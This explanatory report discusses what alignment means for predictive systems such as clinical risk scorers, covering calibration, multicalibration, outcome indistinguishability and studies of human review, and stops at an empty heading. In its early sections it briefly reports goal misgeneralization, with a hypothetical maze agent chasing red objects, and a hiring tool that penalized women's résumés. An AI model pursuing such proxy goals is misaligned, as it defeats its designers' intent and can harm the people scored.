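# What alignment means for predictive systems whose outputs humans cannot judge individually

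## What are predictive systems, and what does alignment usually mean?

A predictive system is a computer model that outputs a number, a class, a ranking or a control signal, rather than text or images for a person to read or view. Hospitals use such systems to estimate risk, weather services to forecast rain, social media companies to order posts and carmakers to control speed. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its best-known methods, developed mainly for chatbots, rely on people comparing two outputs and choosing the better one. People cannot do this confidently for most predictive systems, so aligning those systems has to rely on something other than such comparisons.

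Predictive systems come in four main kinds. A risk scorer takes one person's record and returns the probability of an event, such as a 0.83 probability that a cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. A forecaster estimates the probability of public events, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 58% chance that a candidate wins an election. A recommender outputs a ranking, such as the order of forty videos in a feed. An automatic controller outputs commands to a machine. For example, a car's automatic speed control might output a command to accelerate at 0.6 metres per second squared, and it issues a new command many times a second. A controller predicts only in a loose sense, but it matters here because, like the others, it produces output that nobody reads before it takes effect.

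### How a predictive system learns

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, built a risk scorer from the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. Each patient had 23 features, the facts that go into the model, such as age at diagnosis, cancer stage, type of treatment and income in the patient's area. Each patient also had a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict, which was "alive" or "dead" ten years after the first course of treatment. Of the patients, 74.9% were alive. The model's target is ten-year survival, the general quantity behind the labels.

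Even a label this simple required some decisions. The researchers had to drop all patients who were alive at their last contact with the hospital if that contact came before the ten years were up, because nobody knew what happened to them afterward. The remaining patients seemed somewhat healthier than the original group.

Training is a search for the version of the model that makes the smallest errors on known cases. A formula called the loss measures each error. A common choice, the logistic loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who survived, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave survival a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. In a neural network, the computer changes millions of internal numbers (parameters) a little at a time so that the total loss falls. Vallon and colleagues mainly used an ensemble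 of decision trees instead of a neural network, which is also trained by reducing errors on cases with known labels.

A flexible model can fit the cases it learned from and still do badly on others, so developers hold back some data for testing. Vallon and colleagues set aside 17,087 patients as test data and drew their training data only from the other 68,345. A good test result shows that the model works on patients like these, diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, but it is weaker evidence that the model works on patients today.

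### Calibration and the Brier score

Two measures of probability forecasts come up constantly. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. Suppose a model gives five patients a 0.6 probability of survival each, and three of them survive. The share is 3/5, or 0.6, so the model is calibrated on those five. (Five is far too few for a real check. If each patient truly had a 0.6 chance, exactly three of the five would survive only about 35% of the time.)

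The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Here is a second model's forecast for the same five patients:

| Patient | Probability of survival | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
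| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.74, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.148. The model that assigned 0.6 to everyone scores 0.24 on the same patients, although it was perfectly calibrated. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the prostate cancer data, a model that gave every patient 0.749 would be calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another.

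Both measures need many cases with known outcomes. Neither needs a person to look at one forecast and rate it.

### What alignment means for chatbots and agents

The best-known definition of alignment in the field comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This later became known as intent alignment. It covers a system's motives but not its ability. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned.

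It is hard to see what "trying" could mean for an ensemble of decision trees. Christiano concedes that alignment becomes difficult to talk about at very low levels of capability. He also warns against treating a system's training objective as its motive, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans generally do not aim at it.

In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) apply intent alignment to a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In their view, an aligned model would behave like an ethical physician and err on the side of false alarms. They then replace the motive with two criteria one can calculate. External alignment holds if the chosen loss leads to a model that, combined with a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, gives the human the highest expected utility. Internal alignment holds if training on the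 loss produces a model that minimizes it.

AI safety researchers usually call these two conditions outer and inner alignment, though the match is not exact. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms. Outer alignment means that the training objective expresses what the programmers want. The paper illustrates a failure of inner alignment with a hypothetical software agent that is rewarded for reaching doors and trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the red objects, because going to anything red earned just as much reward in training.

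Hubinger and colleagues confined inner alignment to models that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal objective, and they noted that image classifiers generally do not work that way. Under this definition, most risk scorers have no inner alignment problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the condition and infers a model's goal from its behaviour alone. It explains that misgeneralization arises because two versions of a model can perform equally well on the training data but differently on new data, and partly random details of training determine which version results. This wider definition suits predictive systems, for which inner alignment then means that the trained model satisfies the training objective on new inputs as well as old ones. The terms are not settled, however. Later in their paper, Autor and colleagues use "outer"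 for the task of learning the probabilities and "inner" for the step from probabilities to outputs.

DeepMind's safety researchers drew a related distinction in 2018 between three specifications, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits to Ortega and Maini. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind. The design specification is what they write down, including the loss. The revealed specification is what the finished system does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that must carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. The designers cannot write "without breaking anything" as a formula, so they penalize the robot for being slow and for getting too close to objects, and then see what it does.

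The same brief has an example closer to this report's subject, a tool Amazon developed to score job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Shah and colleagues call a gap between the ideal and design specifications an outer alignment failure, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications an inner one. Amazon's tool failed in the outer sense, because it faithfully reproduced its training data.

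For chatbots and many agents, developers narrow the first gap by training the system on human comparisons. People see two or more outputs for the same input and pick the best. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the original system until its outputs score well on the reward model. In an early experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these choices, without anyone writing a formula for one.

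### Why numbers are harder to compare than texts

Vallon and colleagues outline the same procedure for clinical risk models and find that ranking the outputs is the difficult step. They write that ranking is often trivial when the outputs are two sentences or two images. It is harder if one model gives a patient a ten-year survival probability of 0.31 and another gives 0.38. Neither number shows how the model arrived at it, and few doctors would trust their own estimate to within seven percentage points. Ten years later, the outcome will show only whether the patient survived. If the patient lives, 0.38 will have the smaller squared error (0.384 against 0.476), and if the patient dies, 0.31 will (0.096 against 0.144). It is also unclear whether either number could be *the right one* for a single patient.

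*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) makes the same point about numerical outputs and classes in general, arguing that misalignment is very hard to detect one output at a time. People can still notice extreme errors, as a doctor would with a prediction of 0.95 for a patient close to death, or a passenger when a car brakes far too hard. Comparing texts can also be hard, for example when choosing between two long legal opinions. But human raters can help in far fewer cases when the output is a probability than when it is a paragraph.

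### Where a predictive system can go wrong

People may ask the system to predict the wrong thing. Rudner and Toner give the example of feeds that rank content by expected engagement, such as the time a user will spend on it or the chance of a click. Such a feed can fill up with extremist material for some users because it predicts their engagement accurately.

A model may learn an odd rule even when its target is sensible. In one of the prostate cancer models, average predicted survival was higher at some cancer stages than at lower ones, with everything else held fixed, contrary to what clinicians expect.

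Finally, using the system may change the world it describes. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, discusses predictive policing systems that learn from past arrests. If police use the predictions to send more patrols to the districts with the most arrests, they will make more arrests there, and these go into the next round of training data. Neither outer nor inner alignment obviously covers this feedback, since both terms describe what happens up to when the system produces its output.

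Problems of this last sort contribute to a recent disagreement about whether alignment is a property of a model. Christiano used the word "property" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Overman and colleagues take the idea literally and define an aligned model as a member of a set of functions with some required behaviour, such as predictions that never rise as a given feature rises. LaCroix argues instead that alignment is a matter of governance, and that the question to ask is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) likewise treats alignment as something to manage for as long as the system runs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, denies that verifying a model property could ever settle whether a system is aligned, but grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives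 under restricted conditions.

That concession applies to many predictive systems. A survival model has a fixed list of inputs and one stated output, and a hospital can test whether predicted survival falls as cancer stage rises, but no such test will show whether ten-year survival was the right thing to predict or who should have had a say in choosing it. The two camps are mostly answering different questions, and an owner of a predictive system needs answers to both.

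### Is this just statistics under another name?

A statistician or a safety engineer could fairly say that little of this is new. The Brier score is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Autor and colleagues trace research on weighting some errors more heavily than others back to workshops around 2000. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, already separates requirements in the world from the specifications a machine can meet. It adds that measurement theory separates a concept such as fairness from the proxies used to measure it. Machine learning offers new ways to produce a gap between ideal and revealed specifications, but the gap also occurs in other software and outside software, as Alexander (2018) remarked in *AI and safety*, a post to a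 mailing list for safety engineers.

The complaint is largely correct about the techniques, but one older basis for confidence does not carry over well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a dangerous system, so classical safety assurance also requires a thorough understanding of the system's internal design. Engineers can have that understanding of a railway signal, but they generally do not have it of a neural network.

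The word "alignment" mostly broadens the evaluation. An ordinary test compares a model's outputs with its labels and treats the labels as given. Asking whether the model is aligned also means asking whether those were the right labels, whether the loss reflects how harmful different errors are, and what happens once people act on the output. But the word also suggests motives, which a risk scorer does not have, and it can be stretched to cover any bad result. Großmann objects to this stretching because, if people decide what they intended only after the harm is done, almost any failure counts as misalignment. He proposes fixing the target in advance, which is easier for a system that outputs one number than for a chatbot.

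## Can a single score or forecast be right or wrong?

One patient's survival or death cannot show that a score of 0.31 was wrong, because a single outcome can contradict only a score of exactly 0 or 1. Such a score is supposed to match an individual probability, which is the probability of an event that can happen only once, such as this patient's survival or rain tomorrow. It is unclear whether individual probabilities exist, and data could not reveal them if they did. But data can show that a model is wrong about a group of people, and the useful tests rely on this.

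### Two worlds with the same data

Imagine two worlds in which a disease kills half of its patients. In the 50% world, every patient has a 0.5 chance of recovery. In the fixed world, half of the patients are certain to recover and half are certain to die, and nothing in their medical records separates them. A hospital that follows ten patients from a very large population will see one of 1,024 possible sequences, each with a probability of 1/1,024 in both worlds. Following more patients would not help the hospital tell which world it is in, because the probabilities match for any number of patients.

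A model that gives everyone 0.5 is calibrated in both worlds and has a Brier score of 0.25 in both. Yet in the fixed world, where each patient's true probability is 0 or 1, it is off by 0.5 for every patient. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the same example with rain, where God chooses the rainy days before the start of time. They conclude that data on outcomes do not determine individual probabilities, and they doubt that learning the true ones is a meaningful goal.

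New information can rule out the 50% world. If someone finds a blood test that tells the two halves apart, a model that uses it will have a Brier score of 0. But failing to find such a test doesn't prove that the hospital is in the 50% world. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, add that the answer might already be in the records, but in a form that no feasible computation could extract. In that case, 0.5 for everyone is still the best available forecast.

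### The reference-class problem

One person's probability of an outcome can be estimated as the share of similar people who had that outcome, but everyone belongs to many groups, and the estimate depends on which one is used. This is called the reference-class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. If the first is 10% and the second is 60%, the two estimates are very different, and neither uses all the information.

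An insurer who wants to know whether a man called Sam will die this year can match him on age, sex, smoking and diet, but fewer people match with each new feature, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees no good reason to expect the share of matching people who die to settle on a stable value as features are added. His best-known example is Angelina Jolie, who wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

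Confusion between group and individual risk has also affected the debate on violence risk scores, which courts use in decisions such as parole. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated 95% confidence intervals for the largest of the nine categories into which one tool sorts offenders. They got 0.27 to 0.44 for the group's risk but 0.03 to 0.91 for an individual's, and concluded that the scores were virtually meaningless for individuals. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reject the calculation. Applied to a card game that a player wins 75% of the time, the same method gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal, although the chance of winning that deal is exactly 75%. The method wrongly treats uncertainty about the outcome as uncertainty about the probability.

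But the critics were right that a group's risk doesn't reveal the risk of each member. Imrey and Dawid define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which nobody can observe. A group risk of 0.35 could mean that everyone's risk is 0.35, or that 35% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to.

### From calibration to multicalibration

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting from individual forecasts and asking what they imply about groups. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. But on the odd-numbered days alone, the first forecaster is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of them or none of them.

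The strictest version checks every subset of days that one could pick using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass all these checks, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This still does not determine any single forecast, because either forecaster could change a finite number of them and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass for every possible sequence of weather.

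Multicalibration is a version of calibration that works with limited data. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) out of concern for fairness. Their example is a bank that gives everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The scores are calibrated within the community, but the bank will turn down the community's reliable borrowers along with the rest.

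The definition uses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a small tolerance α. For each group and each score *v*, the share of positive outcomes among the group's members with that score must be within α of *v*. (The formal definition allows some exceptions for scores that very few people receive.) The collection might contain every large group that can be described with four features. It cannot contain every possible group, because a group can consist of one person, and the model would then have to predict every outcome perfectly.

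### An audit in six steps

The method for achieving multicalibration is to look for a group where the model is off, correct its scores there, and repeat. Take 4,000 patients, with 1,000 in each of these cells:

| Recovered | No diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 600 |
| Older | 400 | 200 |

The model gives all 4,000 patients a score of 0.5, which is calibrated overall because 2,000 of them recovered. The audit covers three groups (everyone, older patients, and patients with diabetes) with a tolerance of 0.05. At each step, it takes the patients in one group who currently have the same score, compares that score with the share of them who recovered, and changes their score to that share.

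| Step | Patients | Old score | New score | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Everyone still at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Diabetes, at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Everyone still at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Diabetes, at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | Everyone still at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0025 |

Step 1 makes step 2 necessary because, once the older patients have moved to 0.3, only younger patients remain at 0.5, and 70% of them recovered. A single pass through the groups is therefore not enough.

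However, the loop has to end. Roth and colleagues prove that each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of patients it affects times the square of the gap. Step 1 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections of any given size are possible. Here the score falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

With real data the auditor sees only a sample, and each check depends on the results of earlier ones, so it is easy to mistake noise for a real error and correct for it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this by adding a little randomness to the answers, a technique from data privacy. The number of cases they need grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but steeply as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter. Running time is a bigger problem, because their general method checks the groups one by one. They show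 that a much faster method that worked for every collection of groups would also solve a notoriously hard problem in learning theory, finding rules that beat chance on noisy labels. The corrections can raise the squared error by only a small multiple of the tolerance, and large corrections lower it.

Industry took little interest in multicalibration for years. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the need to list groups by hand, the computation required and the risk of making a model worse. Their tool at Meta takes a list of features instead of groups. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's current scores, and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. Meta uses it on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. In live tests, it beat a standard correction, which adjusts all scores with a single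 curve, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it improved the logistic loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models. Multicalibration is therefore practical at a large scale, and it usually makes predictions better as well as fairer between groups.

It cannot make up for missing information. After six steps, every older patient without diabetes has a score of 0.4. The audit would give the same result if 400 of these patients had been certain to recover and 600 certain to die.

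### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues base their definition of a good model on this limit. They compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the model's scores. For a patient with a score of 0.4, the simulated outcome is "recovered" with 40% probability. A tester is any procedure that takes a record with either its real or its simulated outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of testers if, for every tester in the class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

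The uncorrected model in the example fails this test. One possible tester outputs 1 if the patient is older and recovered. With real outcomes, it outputs 1 for 600 of the 4,000 patients, or 15%. With invented outcomes, it outputs 1 25% of the time, because the model gives the older half a 0.5 chance of recovery. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the share of older patients, 0.5, gives 0.2, the same gap as in the audit in step 1.

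How hard the test is depends on what the tester may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that is auditing a survival model:

| Level | What the board sees | Size of a model that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Records and outcomes | *s*/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the scores of those patients | *s*/ε² |
| Oracle access | Also the score of any patient it asks about, real or made up | *s* × *q*^(1/ε²) |
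| Code access | Also the model's program | *d*^(2^(1/ε²)) |

Size here means the number of elementary logical operations. Each of the board's own tests has size *s* and covers *q* patients, and a patient's record is *d* bits long. The table leaves out constant factors, including those in the exponents. Passing with no access amounts to getting the average right in each group, and passing with sample access amounts to multicalibration.

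The limit on the computation a model may need rises sharply once the board can ask its own questions. With ε at 0.1 and only two questions per test, the formula for oracle access gives about 10³⁰ times *s*. These figures are upper limits, but Dwork and colleagues also show that, under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a well-known counting problem, some cases do require a model that uses far more computation than the tests it has to pass. They conclude from this that an auditor needs more than a list of past scores and should at least be able to query the model.

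A model that passes may still be far from the true probabilities. In the fixed world, a model that assigns 0.5 to everyone passes at every level, as long as no tester in the class can tell the two halves apart.

### When two calibrated models disagree

Suppose one hospital's model uses only age, and another's uses only diabetes status. For the 4,000 patients above, the age model gives younger patients 0.7 and older ones 0.3. The diabetes model gives 0.6 to patients without diabetes and 0.4 to those with it. Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet an older patient without diabetes gets 0.3 from the age model and 0.6 from the diabetes model.

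Roth and colleagues show that a large disagreement of this kind can be used to test which model is better. The patients whom the diabetes model scores more than 0.2 higher than the other model does are the 1,000 older patients without diabetes, and 40% of them recovered. Both models are therefore wrong about this group, and the diabetes model is further off. Moving its score for these patients from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. The same step for younger patients with diabetes moves the diabetes model's score from 0.4 to 0.6. The procedure, called Reconcile, then stops because no disagreement larger than 0.2 remains.

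In general, if two models differ by more than a chosen amount on a large enough share of people, at least one of them must be clearly wrong about the average outcome in some large group, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Wide disagreement can therefore persist only if the models' owners don't accept the corrections. For example, a hospital that insists on a one-page scoring sheet may have to live with the disagreement, because the corrected model may not fit on the sheet.

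The procedure guarantees only that the models agree, and their forecasts can still be wrong. In the example, older patients with diabetes still get 0.3 from one model and 0.4 from the other, although only 20% of them recovered. The corrected diabetes model is no longer even calibrated, since it now gives all younger patients 0.6 and 70% of them recovered. A stricter threshold of 0.05 would bring both models to 0.4 for older patients without diabetes, but that is still a group average.

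Even a small remaining disagreement between the models can matter if a doctor treats patients with scores above 0.35 differently from those with lower scores. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Du and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the models also agree on the best action for each person.

Suppose that two models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They argue that because such people are rare, society can treat them generously, either by using whichever score favours them or by sending their cases to a panel of experts, though whether experts would improve on the models is a separate question.

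The guarantee requires a lot of fresh data at that level of precision. The number of cases that Roth and colleagues prove sufficient grows as 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree and ε is the size of disagreement that counts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 100,000 cases for 10% of people and a difference of 0.1. For Kasey's 1% and one percentage point, it is ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Fewer cases may be enough in practice, but no hospital could rely on the proof for that degree of agreement.

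### Deciding about one person

All these tests evaluate many scores together, but a patient has to decide once. The physicist Appleby argues in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* (2004) that every probability is about a single case at the moment someone uses it. A patient told that an operation carries some probability of brain damage has to decide whether to take that risk, and either way applies the number to that one operation.

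Appleby adds that tests on groups also rely on single-case probabilities. If a coin is fair, the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will almost certainly lie between 48% and 52%. Someone who sees 55% heads and concludes that the coin isn't fair is relying on a probability for that single run of 10,000 tosses. Anyone who assumes that the probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss also assumes that each toss has a probability.

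This is a good objection to the claim that probabilities are only frequencies, but it does not help anyone choose between 0.31 and 0.38, because Appleby does not think that individual probabilities are physical facts either. For Appleby, a probability expresses what a person can reasonably expect and always involves some guesswork. Dawid's view is similar. He would give his own betting odds for a prisoner who is up for parole, and ask others to trust them only if his forecasts had passed enough calibration tests. He refuses to be judged on how close he comes to the objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!"

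*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) proposes justifying policies instead of single predictions. On this view, every probability is the output of a method, which includes a choice of what to measure and a model that turns the measurements into a number. Jolie was entitled to call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that another sound method could have given her a different number.

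Höltgen's main example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1, getting wet without it is a loss of 3, and the other two cases involve no loss. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it, so carrying it is better when *p* is above 0.25. If the forecast is 0.4 on each of 100 days and the forecasts are calibrated, it will rain on 40 of those days. The total loss will be exactly 60 if the person always carries the umbrella and 120 if they never do. They can know this in advance without knowing which days will be wet or taking a view on whether each day had a "true" probability of 0.4.

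A hospital that treats thousands of patients can defend a cutoff in the same way. It needs calibration within each set of patients for whom the stakes are equal, which is a reason to want multicalibration rather than calibration alone. (Omniprediction, the attempt to train one model for users with many different costs, builds on this connection.)

The argument is weakest for rare and serious decisions. Höltgen accepts that someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes too few such choices to rely on calibration across them, and suggests that more caution may be sensible there than in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Even for one patient, a method's good record is still some reason to expect an event more strongly when the method gives it a higher score, but it does not guarantee that patient's outcome.

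## What do people add when they review single outputs?

No one can tell from a single outcome that a score was wrong, but a person who looks at the case might still notice the error. Some researchers have tested this by asking experts to choose between two models' outputs for the same patient. Others have let people overrule a score and measured whether their decisions improved. In most of these studies, the reviewers added little. They helped mainly when they had information about the case that the model lacked, or noticed something in it that the model did not detect.

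### Choosing between two explanations

Few doctors could say whether 0.31 or 0.38 is the better score, so Vallon and colleagues gave clinicians SHAP charts of how two models had arrived at their predictions. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) splits a prediction into contributions from each feature. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the patient's features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes each time. The size of each change depends on the order of the features, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

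Suppose a model's average predicted survival is 0.75. For one patient, knowing only his age would lower the prediction to 0.60, knowing only his cancer stage would lower it to 0.65, and knowing both lowers it to 0.40.

| Order | Contribution of age | Contribution of stage |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Stage first | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The two averages add up to −0.35, the change from 0.75 to 0.40. A SHAP chart draws them as bars, which describe the model's arithmetic and do not show that age or stage causes anything.

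One model was constrained by medical knowledge so that its predicted survival could never rise with cancer stage or any of eight other features, while the other was unconstrained. The researchers trained both on only 400 patients, a size at which they perform about equally well on average but behave differently. Six clinicians with expertise in prostate cancer each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two charts side by side in random order, showing the five features that mattered most to each model. They chose the chart with the prediction they thought was better and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Beforehand, they had watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions testing their understanding of the charts, but nobody had told them how the models differed.

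The clinicians chose the constrained model in 103 of the 216 comparisons (47.7%, 95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about as often as expected by chance. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they chose the constrained model (2.62) or the other one (2.65).

Clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations were further apart. Vallon and colleagues measured this distance by adding up the absolute differences between the models' SHAP values for a patient. Each extra unit of distance raised the log-odds of choosing the constrained model by 0.2947 (p = 0.031). This multiplies the odds by about 1.34, so a 50% chance of choosing it would become about 57%. The researchers see this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart when the differences are large enough, and that developers might therefore one day train risk models on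 clinicians' preferences.

The overall rate makes this hard to accept. If the clinicians chose the constrained model less than half the time overall, and more often as the distance grew, they must have leaned towards the unconstrained model when the distance was small. The researchers had also made the task easier than it would be in practice by taking their nine pairs of models from the quarter of pairs that differed most, and half of the patients from the quarter whose explanations differed most. These 216 choices would have given a model almost nothing to learn from.

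The clinicians may have been right, since neither model was known to be more accurate for any particular patient. The chart may also have been the wrong thing to show them, because the constraint concerns how predictions change from one cancer stage to the next. A chart for one patient can show that his stage lowered his predicted survival, but not that a higher stage would have raised it. Each patient went to only one clinician, so the experiment also cannot show whether two clinicians would have agreed.

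### When people can overrule a score

Reviewers more often see a single score and decide whether to follow it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements about events such as operations and car accidents were true. Each statement came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI, on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (true), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers had generated the supposed AI verdicts themselves so that 89% were correct for one group and 54% for the other.

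The better AI had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90 on its own, meaning there was a 90% chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants who saw this AI's verdicts reached only 0.76. With the weaker AI, participants reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from that AI's own 0.54.

People resisted the AI's verdicts more when it called a statement a lie. They moved those verdicts an average of 19.4 points towards "true", but when the AI called a statement true, they moved the verdict only 5.3 points the other way. They also disagreed more with confident verdicts. The scale partly explains this, because someone who disagrees with a verdict of −45 has room to move it in only one direction. But the scale is symmetrical, so it cannot explain why people resisted verdicts of "lie" more than verdicts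 of "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, see a downside to accusing someone of lying and overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a lie detector was 69% accurate alone and no better than chance once people could overrule or adjust it. Both results come from tasks that laypeople do badly without help, and the comparison of AUCs was exploratory. Experts doing their own jobs might behave differently.

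Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers relied on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher of the two.

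Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown, a difference of 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on decisions. But the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be as high as about 1.1 points, which would increase these applicants' chances by roughly a quarter. In nearly half of the cases, the two scores also differed by only one tenth of the ranking, which an officer could reasonably ignore.

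The experiment does not show that the officers corrected bad scores, because officers who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but that would have happened anyway, since the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions.

A score can also help people who do not follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The algorithm relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and had no information about the current allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams could look at the score for about half of the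 households, chosen at random, and they did so in at least 73% of cases.

Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging but statistically fragile. The teams seem to have chosen better among the reports. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to the new allegation.

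The trial compared social workers who had the algorithm's score with social workers who did not, so it mainly measured what the algorithm added to their work. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They based this estimate on simulations, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide.

It is harder to find out whether judges improve on risk scores, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies that try to get around this problem. In one, Kleinberg and colleagues made use of courts' random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In their simulations, following an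 algorithm's recommendations could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

Real courts have not seen gains of this size. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases and, according to Grimon and Mills, only one judge. The court followed the recommendations in 70% of the cases where it received them, and its error rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without recommendations.

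Some judges beat the algorithm. Among 62 judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, the better ones responded to details missing from the algorithm's data, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones also used extra information, but it was less useful. For example, they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from the algorithm's advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. Letting judges overrule the algorithm therefore helps with some judges and does harm with others, and a court cannot tell which judges do better from how often they overrule it.

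### Testing whether experts know more than the model

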